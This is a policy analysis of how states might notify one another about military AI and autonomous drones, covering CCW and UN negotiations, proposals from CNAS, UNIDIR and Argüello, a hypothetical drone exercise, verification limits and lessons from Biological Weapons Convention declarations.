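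On 21 November the conference mandated the expert group to draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028. States will decide whether to make it a binding protocol or a voluntary framework only when the drafting ends. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, defended the result as a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate binding rules, and Ziegler (2026) also judged the outcome modest in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*.

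The decision gives supporters of notification two more years to propose it, but the legal form of any agreement is still undecided. A voluntary framework would need practical content, which notices or incident reports could supply. Governments that want a treaty may therefore resist such proposals until the form is settled, for fear of making a voluntary framework look adequate. They could reduce that risk by proposing the same reporting clause for either form. Treaties commonly include reporting duties, as the one on cluster munitions does, and a state could start following the clause before the treaty entered into force.

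### The General Assembly's resolutions

The General Assembly decides by vote, so no single country can block a resolution, but its resolutions on these subjects are not binding. It has addressed autonomous weapons and military AI in separate resolutions.

According to Stop Killer Robots (2025), 156 states supported a 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons. It called on the CCW's members to complete the expert group's elements "with a view to future negotiation". The campaign's *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* covers another resolution on the subject. These votes show how many governments want the Geneva talks to produce something, but they are poor evidence of support for transparency, because a government can favour a ban without wishing to report on its own forces.

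The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on military AI, 79/239, in December 2024 despite Russian opposition. It adopted a second, 80/58, in 2025, with the United States voting against it.

*Capacity-Building as Risk-Reduction Infrastructure for Military AI* (Argüello, 2026) summarises Resolution 80/58 as reaffirming that international law applies to military AI throughout its life cycle, from before the design stage through testing, sale, deployment and use to retirement. States must therefore obey the law when they deploy military AI, which is different from having to announce the deployment. The resolution also calls for narrowing the gap in AI between developed and developing countries, and links this to cooperation and training.

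The Assembly's texts are broader in scope than the Geneva talks and also cover decision-support software, so a proposal to report incidents involving such software would at least be on topic in the Assembly.

### The June 2026 exchanges in Geneva

UNODA held informal exchanges on military AI in Geneva in June 2026. Vestner and Cleobury (2026) write in *AI in the Military Domain* that the recent UN discussions add a new forum on the subject.

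Irma Argüello of the NPSGlobal Foundation, a non-governmental organisation, spoke there on 16 June and expanded the remarks into a policy brief the next month. Argüello argues that without some cooperation states may not know "what others are deploying, what failed, what was intentional, what was accidental". The brief recommends a package of eight forms of cooperation, open to all states, ranging from shared terminology and advice on buying AI systems to joint exercises and the safe retirement of old software.

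Argüello's section on incidents comes closest to notification. States would name points of contact and agree on procedures for voluntarily telling one another about serious incidents, near misses and events that others could misread. Argüello also proposes report templates and ways to distinguish an accident or malfunction from a deliberate act.

This is close to the incident procedure that Miotto would borrow from the Vienna Document, and it would be open to countries outside the OSCE. A false report of a malfunction would be just as hard to disprove. Argüello's emphasis on records helps a little, because a state willing to share its logs could use them to support its account.

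| Measure | Who raised it | Who would receive the information |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange of practice on legal reviews | December 2025 draft, with strong British support | Other states, if a government chooses to share |
| Investigation and reporting of possible violations | December 2025 draft | The state's own authorities |
| Logs of how a weapon functioned | Utrecht University | The state's own investigators |
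| Voluntary reports of serious incidents | Argüello | Other states, through contact points |
| Advance notice of exercises or deployments | Not in the December 2025 draft | No one |

Non-governmental speakers, who have no forces of their own to report on, proposed two of these measures. Governments have found it easier to support the first two measures, which let each state decide what information it shares with other countries.

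### Secrecy, overlapping forums and workload

Governments cite secrecy more plainly than any other reason for caution. The December draft includes a national security exception even for the exchange of legal procedures, and Türkiye added its own reservation about source code and data.

Argüello replies that countries can cooperate without trusting one another or starting with anything sensitive. In the nuclear field, countries that distrusted one another still developed shared procedures and communication channels, because an accident in one place could harm people far away. Reviews by foreign experts have helped improve nuclear safety without necessarily revealing secrets. Armies could similarly begin by comparing how they test systems or investigate failures.

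The comparison fits some measures better than others. Argüello accepts that military AI may not allow inspections as intrusive as those for nuclear material. Starting with harmless subjects might build habits that make notices possible later, but it does not answer the objection that notices would reveal the time and place of a deployment.

Russia, citing concern about duplication, told the preparatory committee that the CCW is the best place to discuss autonomous weapons and that discussing them in other forums would be counterproductive. It had made a similar argument at the OSCE in 2025, when it objected to a session on military technology. The United Kingdom also called the CCW "uniquely suited" to the subject, but did not object to other forums in that statement. The UN secretary-general's 2025 report on military AI also recorded concern about fragmentation.

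Supporters of wider talks can answer that the Geneva group covers a narrower subject. Argüello points out that it discusses autonomy, weapons, human control and humanitarian law, which leaves out much of how armies buy and use AI. This answer is convincing for decision-support software. The wider talks would overlap with the Geneva group's work on drones and uncrewed boats. But the group works by consensus, so sending everything there would give each of its 128 members a veto, and Russia sees no convincing case for new restrictions.

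Workload is a more practical difficulty. Over three years the expert group held 30 days of formal meetings and many informal consultations. In the last week, delegates returned at 7:30 p.m. after a day of debate to negotiate the passage on human control. A country with two or three diplomats for all disarmament matters can hardly follow both these talks and a second set on military AI, a complaint delegates also made at UNIDIR's 2024 workshop.

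Governments would also have to do more work at home to report incidents. Argüello expects most countries to buy military AI rather than develop it, and some will depend on foreign companies that control the updates and hold much of the technical information. If a purchased drone crossed a border after an update, the country that owned it might have to ask the supplier what had changed before telling its neighbour anything. Argüello therefore proposes that buyers secure the right to audit such systems in their contracts, and that they receive model clauses and ready-made reporting forms. This help would make incident reports from smaller states more reliable, but governments would have to arrange it before the purchase, well ahead of any agreement on notification.

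## What the proposals borrow and what a notice could reveal

Only two of the proposals would have a state announce a deployment or exercise in advance. In CNAS's 2021 report, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre suggested sharing information about deployments of autonomous systems in disputed areas. UNIDIR's 2025 road map lists notice of "certain AI-enabled exercises or deployments". Neither proposal sets a notice period. The others would mostly have states describe their policies and weapons in general terms, or contact one another after something goes wrong.

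| Proposal | What a state would tell others | Trigger | Timing | Recipient | Source agreement | Means of checking | Government response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egel, 2021 | Partly autonomous weapons, human control, doctrine | None | No date set | OSCE states | Vienna Document | Visits | Russia opposes the topic at the OSCE |
| Miotto, 2025 | Plans, new equipment, accidents | New type of weapon, or an incident | Regular exchange; after an incident | OSCE states, or others by agreement | Vienna Document | Questions and demonstrations | Same Russian opposition |
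| CNAS, 2021 | Deployments in disputed areas | Deployment | Before it, with no set period | The other side's military | Incidents at Sea Agreement | Watching behaviour | No agreement |
| CNAS, 2024 | Loss of control, unarmed-only areas, suspension of rules | Each of these events | As it happens | The United States and China | Incidents at Sea Agreement and US–China memorandum | Sight, radar, radio | Militaries meet, with no public mention of uncrewed vehicles |
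| UNIDIR list, 2024 | Doctrine and situations that may escalate | None | Perhaps yearly | Other armed forces | Several fields | None specified | 3.4 out of 4 for acceptability |
| UNIDIR road map, 2025 | "Certain" exercises or deployments | Left open | Left open | Left open | None named | None specified | None recorded |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | "Appropriate information" on implementation | None | No date set | Not specified | None named | None | 58 endorsements, then a halt in 2025 |
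| REAIM Pathways, 2026 | Policies, oversight, review methods | None | No date set | Other states | None named | Visits, where feasible | 45 endorsements, without the United States or China |
| Geneva draft, December 2025 | Practice in legal reviews | None | No date set | Other states | None named | None | Two more years of drafting |
| Argüello, 2026 | Serious incidents and near misses | An incident | After it | Other states | Nuclear safety practice | Shared logs | None recorded |

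The Vienna Document gives states the right to check notices through inspections. None of the ten proposals includes a similar right, so a recipient would have to rely on its own radar, on visits that the host chose to arrange, or on trust.

### Devices from arms agreements

Four of the ideas come almost unchanged from agreements on conventional forces. Egel's register extends the yearly reports in which OSCE states list their major weapons. Miotto takes the demonstration of new equipment and the contact point for incidents from the Vienna Document. The rules for encounters between uncrewed ships and aircraft come from the Incidents at Sea Agreement and its successors.

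Thomas Shugart argues in CNAS's 2024 report that states accept a new norm more readily when it seems to extend rules they already follow. Borrowing also lets negotiators start from wording that their governments have approved, but they inherit the gaps in that wording, such as definitions of a warship that leave out uncrewed vessels.

Measures such as contact points and minimum distances transfer well because they don't depend on a threshold. A contact point can take a call about any machine, and a rule about keeping 500 metres away can apply to an uncrewed boat as easily as to a frigate. The Vienna Document's rule on announcing exercises does need a threshold, and none of the proposals sets a number of drones above which an exercise must be announced. This may be why they make so little use of exercise notification, the measure with which the European system began.

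Puscas warns that older measures may be of limited use as templates for AI, because the technology has many uses in many fields. The warning applies most to registers, because a government can list a tank but may run the same targeting software in a drone, a truck and a headquarters.

### Ideas from AI companies and European law

Other ideas come from outside arms control. System cards, the documents that Miotto thinks armies will refuse to exchange, come from AI developers. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence: Workshop Proceedings* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) recommends them for use between states. The AI company OpenAI and a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, hosted the workshop, which dealt with foundation models. Developers train these models on vast amounts of data and then adapt them to many tasks.

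System cards describe a model's uses and limits, including how it performed when testers tried to make it misbehave. Makers of aircraft and medicines write similar documents. For military systems, Shoker and colleagues would have the cards also cover the risk that operators rely too much on the machine, to help outsiders interpret its behaviour after an accident. Their example is a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone in Libya, which a 2021 UN report described as an autonomous weapon deployed in the fighting. Experts disputed that description. A card could have described what the drone was able to do, but not which mode its operator had chosen that day.

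The workshop also recommended sharing incidents, as airlines, hospitals and cyber security teams do. Participants could not agree on which events would count, or why a party would report its own failures accurately. Shoker and colleagues mention that other industries use anonymous data and trusted third parties to overcome reluctance to report. Those methods are better suited to shared learning than to urgently explaining an incident to a neighbouring state.

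Romansky (2025), in *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures Around Artificial Intelligence*, draws on the European Union's AI Act of 2024. The Act does not cover systems built only for military use, but Romansky, who coordinates the Global Commission set up at the first REAIM summit, thinks it still offers a method. Legislators turned broad principles into specific duties, consulted companies and experts through formal groups, and created a board to oversee the result. They also sorted uses of AI by risk. The Act bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and sets strict conditions for others, such as software that helps decide whom to hire. Chatbots must carry a label, while spam filters face only voluntary codes.

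Similar tiers could help define the word "certain" in UNIDIR's road map. Software that plans fuel deliveries might need no notice, unarmed drones with AI navigation might go into a yearly report, and armed drones that search for targets near a border might require a letter in advance. Governments would argue over the boundaries, but they would be discussing specific systems.

The Act's enforcement is much harder to copy. A European authority can demand a company's test records, and the company has to comply if it wants to sell its product. No authority has that power over an army. Romansky accepts that an international body for military AI would be unlikely to impose penalties, and suggests starting with one that gathers and shares expertise, perhaps with UNIDIR's help.

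### An exercise with 5,000 drones

In a hypothetical case, an OSCE state plans a ten-day exercise on its own territory, 40 kilometres from a neighbour's border, starting on 1 June. It will use 2,000 soldiers, 30 tanks and 5,000 armed autonomous drones. The drones search in groups for vehicles and wait for an operator to approve each attack. A drone that loses contact with its operator flies home.

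The Vienna Document would not require notice, because the host is 7,000 soldiers and 220 tanks below the thresholds and drones don't count towards either. The drones' flights would not require notice by themselves either. So the neighbour would find no entry in the annual calendar, receive no letter by 20 April and have no right to send observers.

If the neighbour noticed the drones gathering, it could ask the host about unusual military activity, but the host might reply, as Russia did in February 2022, that the exercise was below the threshold. The neighbour could also ask to inspect the area, provided the host had not already accepted its yearly quota of inspections.

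Under Egel's measures, the neighbour would have learned that the host owns this type of drone and that operators approve its attacks. The host might also invite the neighbour to watch. Under Miotto's measures, the neighbour could have read about the purchase in a defence plan and seen one of the drones at a demonstration. It could also expect a call if a drone strayed over the border in June. Neither author proposes that the host give the date, place or size of the exercise.

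The information sharing that Horowitz and Scharre suggest would not apply, because nobody disputes who owns the land. Shugart wrote his rules for American and Chinese forces, but if these two neighbours adopted them, the host would supply a radio frequency for contacting the drones, where feasible, and report any that stopped responding to their operators. Argüello's contact points would serve much the same purpose as Miotto's.

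A host could carry out nearly all of these proposals and still surprise its neighbour on 1 June. At the yearly military talks on UNIDIR's 2024 list, the host's officers could have explained in March what the drones do when they lose contact. Under the Political Declaration, the REAIM texts and the Geneva draft, the neighbour would learn at most how the host trains operators, oversees its systems and reviews weapons. Only UNIDIR's phrase from 2025 could cover the exercise itself, and even then the neighbour might get just one sentence, two days ahead.

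A useful notice would need only a few lines beyond the Vienna form. The host could state the largest number of drones in the air at once, the hours and area of flight, and how close the drones will come to the border. It could also state whether they carry live warheads, what they do if they lose contact, and the duty officer's telephone number.

Choosing what should trigger a notice is harder. If states had to announce any exercise with 1,000 or more drones, a host could avoid the rule by holding several exercises with 900 each, or by bringing 5,000 and claiming to have 900. Governments could instead require notice of any exercise with armed drones within 50 kilometres of a border. The neighbour's radar might then detect drones that flew there unannounced.

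### What a recipient could check

Puscas describes a test for such measures that UN experts on outer space devised in 2013. They asked who should carry out a measure, what it consists of, why it is useful, and when and how it should happen. They also asked who could confirm that it had happened, which is the difficult question for a notice about drones.

Shugart gives two lists in CNAS's 2024 report, the first of which covers what a rival could verify about uncrewed systems. A rival could track the position, speed and altitude of those it can observe, see their markings and lights, and compare any identification signals they broadcast with its own sensor data. It could also watch whether they follow agreed rules in routine encounters and, in some cases, see whether they carry weapons.

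In the invented exercise, the neighbour could therefore check the area, the hours and the distance from the border. It could watch drones turn back at the edge of the exercise area day after day.

A rival could not readily verify the things on the second list. One is whether a machine is operating by itself or under remote control. Shugart calls autonomy "mostly a function of software", so an autonomous drone and a remotely controlled one may look identical. Another is what a drone will do in an extreme case, such as when a foreign aircraft comes very close or opens fire, and the neighbour would learn little about that from ten days of orderly flying.

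The number of machines in an area is also on the second list. A recipient can count the drones it sees, but small ones are easy to hide, and the neighbour could not tell from its radar whether the host had brought 5,000 drones or 8,000. This is a problem for anyone who wants to add drones to the Vienna Document's thresholds, because a numerical threshold worked tolerably for tanks, but the number of drones is one of the hardest facts to check.

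Ownership is also difficult to establish, because manufacturers sell the same models to many countries and private contractors operate some vessels for navies. A notice could help even without verification. If a drone crossed the border from the announced area on an announced day, the neighbour would know whom to call, and the host could hardly deny owning it.

Shugart lists the presence of nuclear weapons on an uncrewed vehicle among the facts that a rival could not readily verify. Yet the ban on putting them there is the only rule in his fuller agreement from which he would allow no exemption. Two governments might keep the ban because neither wants to put a nuclear weapon on a drone boat, but they could not use their compliance to prove good faith.

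Inspectors could fill some of the gaps, for example by counting drones in their crates. They would still struggle to inspect the software, and some governments would not admit them. According to CNAS, China tends to think that verification favours the stronger side, and some Chinese experts believe the United States used arms control inspections to gain access to Soviet society.

Shugart mentions in a note that a rival might also provoke a drone to find out how it reacts. A fighter pilot could fly straight at an uncrewed aircraft to see whether it turns away, learning something no notice had disclosed. This is a dangerous way to verify a drone's behavior, and a notice giving the date and place of an exercise would make it easier to arrange.

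### When the software changes after the notice

Suppose the host in the invented case sends a full notice on 20 April, including the line about drones flying home when they lose contact. On 12 May its engineers install an update, after which a drone that loses contact keeps searching and may attack without approval. The drones look the same, and the number, dates and area in the notice are still correct. Only the line about lost contact is now false, and the official who wrote it may not know.

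The neighbour would be worse off than if it had heard nothing. Its officers might jam a drone near the border because they expect it to turn round, and the drone might attack them instead.

None of the proposals has a rule for this. Shoker and colleagues point out a related weakness in system cards, which often describe a model as it was before its final training, while the public uses the later version. Software that learns in the field is even harder to describe, because its behaviour can change without any update for the owner to report.

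States could report every software update, but an army may install dozens a year, most of them trivial, and a rival could study the reports to see what had needed fixing. States could instead promise to freeze the software from the notice until the end of the exercise. But few commanders would agree to fly 5,000 drones with a fault their engineers already knew how to repair, and no outsider could check that a state had kept its promise.

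It would be more practical for the host to promise limits on what the drones do. If the host promises that they will stay inside a given area, fly only in daylight and carry no live warheads, the notice remains true after any update that respects those limits. The neighbour can check the first two by radar. The host would need to correct the notice only when an update changed a stated limit, the operator's role in an attack, or what a drone does when it loses contact.

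Entries in a standing register would go out of date in the same way. Governments could give each entry an expiry date, so a foreign officer looking up a drone would know when to stop relying on its description.

### Secrecy and deception

The most common objection to notices is that they help an enemy. A Russian official gave this as one reason for withholding data from the OSCE in 2023, and it explains why Miotto avoids software altogether. Much of the information in a drone notice would be less sensitive than it sounds, since a neighbour with good radar would see the exercise area once the drones took off. The notice mainly removes surprise, which a state that is only training should not need.

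Shoker and colleagues reply more generally that research on making AI models safer is largely separate from research on making them more capable, so companies often publish their safety research while guarding their capabilities research. An army could similarly explain the safety features of its weapons without revealing their range or accuracy.

The separation is less clear in war. A drone's response to losing contact is a safety feature, but an enemy with a jammer would also want to know it. If the drones fly home when they lose contact, the enemy can jam them to make them leave. A host might reasonably describe this response only for training flights and say that the drones may behave differently in combat. The description would then be useful to the neighbour during the exercise but perhaps worthless in a war.

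Testing raises a similar difficulty. Horowitz and Scharre would like states to explain how they test military AI, but they acknowledge that a rival could copy the methods and field more effective weapons. They leave open whether it is worse to face an enemy's reliable drones or its unreliable ones. They suggest describing only the general process, which makes the exchange less dangerous but also less useful.

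A second objection is that states will lie. They may exaggerate what their systems can do in order to deter a rival, or understate it to put one off guard. The risk may be greater for democracies, which Horowitz and Scharre think often keep agreements more faithfully than other states, partly because their own officials check compliance. A democracy that held back a weapon because it believed a rival's assurances could therefore lose more than the rival would.

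That danger is greatest where a notice leads the recipient to lower its guard. A neighbour notified of an exercise does not have to lower its guard as far, since it can keep its air defences on alert and compare what it sees with what the host announced. A careful recipient would give much more weight to a statement about the exercise area than to one about human control, because a false statement about the area may be discovered within hours, while a false one about human control may never be.

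### The record of biological weapons declarations

Many reports are incomplete or wrong for more ordinary reasons than deceit. The Biological Weapons Convention bans an entire class of weapons but has no verification system. Under an exchange they agreed in 1986, its members report each year on matters such as laboratories, defence research, disease outbreaks and vaccine factories. These declarations cover the previous year, so they resemble Egel's register more than notice of an exercise.

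Participation has improved but is far from complete. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025) counts 106 declarations in 2023, the first year with more than a hundred, and 113 in 2024. By mid-August 2025, 101 had arrived for that year. The Convention has 189 members, so about two in five sent nothing even in 2024. Many declarations are also late, such as Nigeria's in 2025, which arrived on 11 August. The BWC Implementation Support Unit's *How to submit* gives the deadline as 15 April but adds that a late declaration is much better than none.

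Some governments lack trained staff, but Puscas reports that unwillingness is the larger and more persistent problem. Declarations may also contain mistakes because officials were short of time or ministries failed to coordinate, and some report no major change even though the country's biotechnology industry has plainly grown. Even honest errors can create the suspicion that the system is supposed to remove. Shearer, Potter and colleagues, in *BWC confidence building measures*, add that few people analyse the declarations and that access to many is restricted.

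The forms are also dated. States last changed them in 2011, and then only slightly, according to a United Nations transcript from August 2025. Biology can change a lot in fifteen years, and military software can change even more. If governments had written a form for drones in 2011, it would probably have had no line for what a drone does without its operator.

Reform is slow because the members decide by consensus and want different things. A shorter form might bring in more declarations with less information, while a longer one might discourage governments from submitting one. Russia wants states to report military medical and biological work they carry out in other countries, and was still pressing for this in August 2026 (CBW Events, *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group*, 2026). The group drafting the changes is due to hold its last session from 7 to 11 December 2026, before a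 review conference in 2027.

One benefit of the declarations would carry over to military AI. To fill in the forms, a government has to find out what its own laboratories are doing, and ministries that rarely talk to each other have to share information. A defence ministry that had to list its autonomous systems might discover that the army and the navy had bought the same drone and configured it to behave differently.

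### Notices in a crisis

States may also stop notifying when tension rises, which is when their neighbours most want to hear from them. In February 2023, after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States, the Chinese military refused a hotline call from the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin. Some researchers cited by Shoker and colleagues thought the Chinese military saw such openness as a disadvantage. Another pointed to officers' fear of being blamed for a mistake or of bringing bad news to a superior.

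Shugart replies in CNAS's 2024 report that confidence-building measures can still make a crisis less likely by preventing accidents in ordinary times. This argument is reasonable for rules about keeping a safe distance but less convincing for advance notice, because a neighbour has little trouble interpreting a drone exercise when relations are good.

A better defence of notices is that their absence can serve as a warning. If a state has announced every drone exercise near the border for ten years and then holds one unannounced, its neighbour has good reason to raise the alarm. Puscas observes that even voluntary reporting creates an expectation, and that other governments have reacted sternly when a state abruptly dropped a long-standing practice.

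A missing notice is a warning only where notices normally arrive. Two in five members of the Biological Weapons Convention send no declaration, so nobody can infer anything from one more missing form. Two neighbours who exchanged short, regular notices about drones near their common border would get a clearer warning from a missed notice than members of a worldwide scheme that many governments ignored. The warning would still be ambiguous, because the silent government might be preparing an attack, protesting about something unrelated, or waiting for an official to return from leave. Its neighbour would have to telephone to find out.
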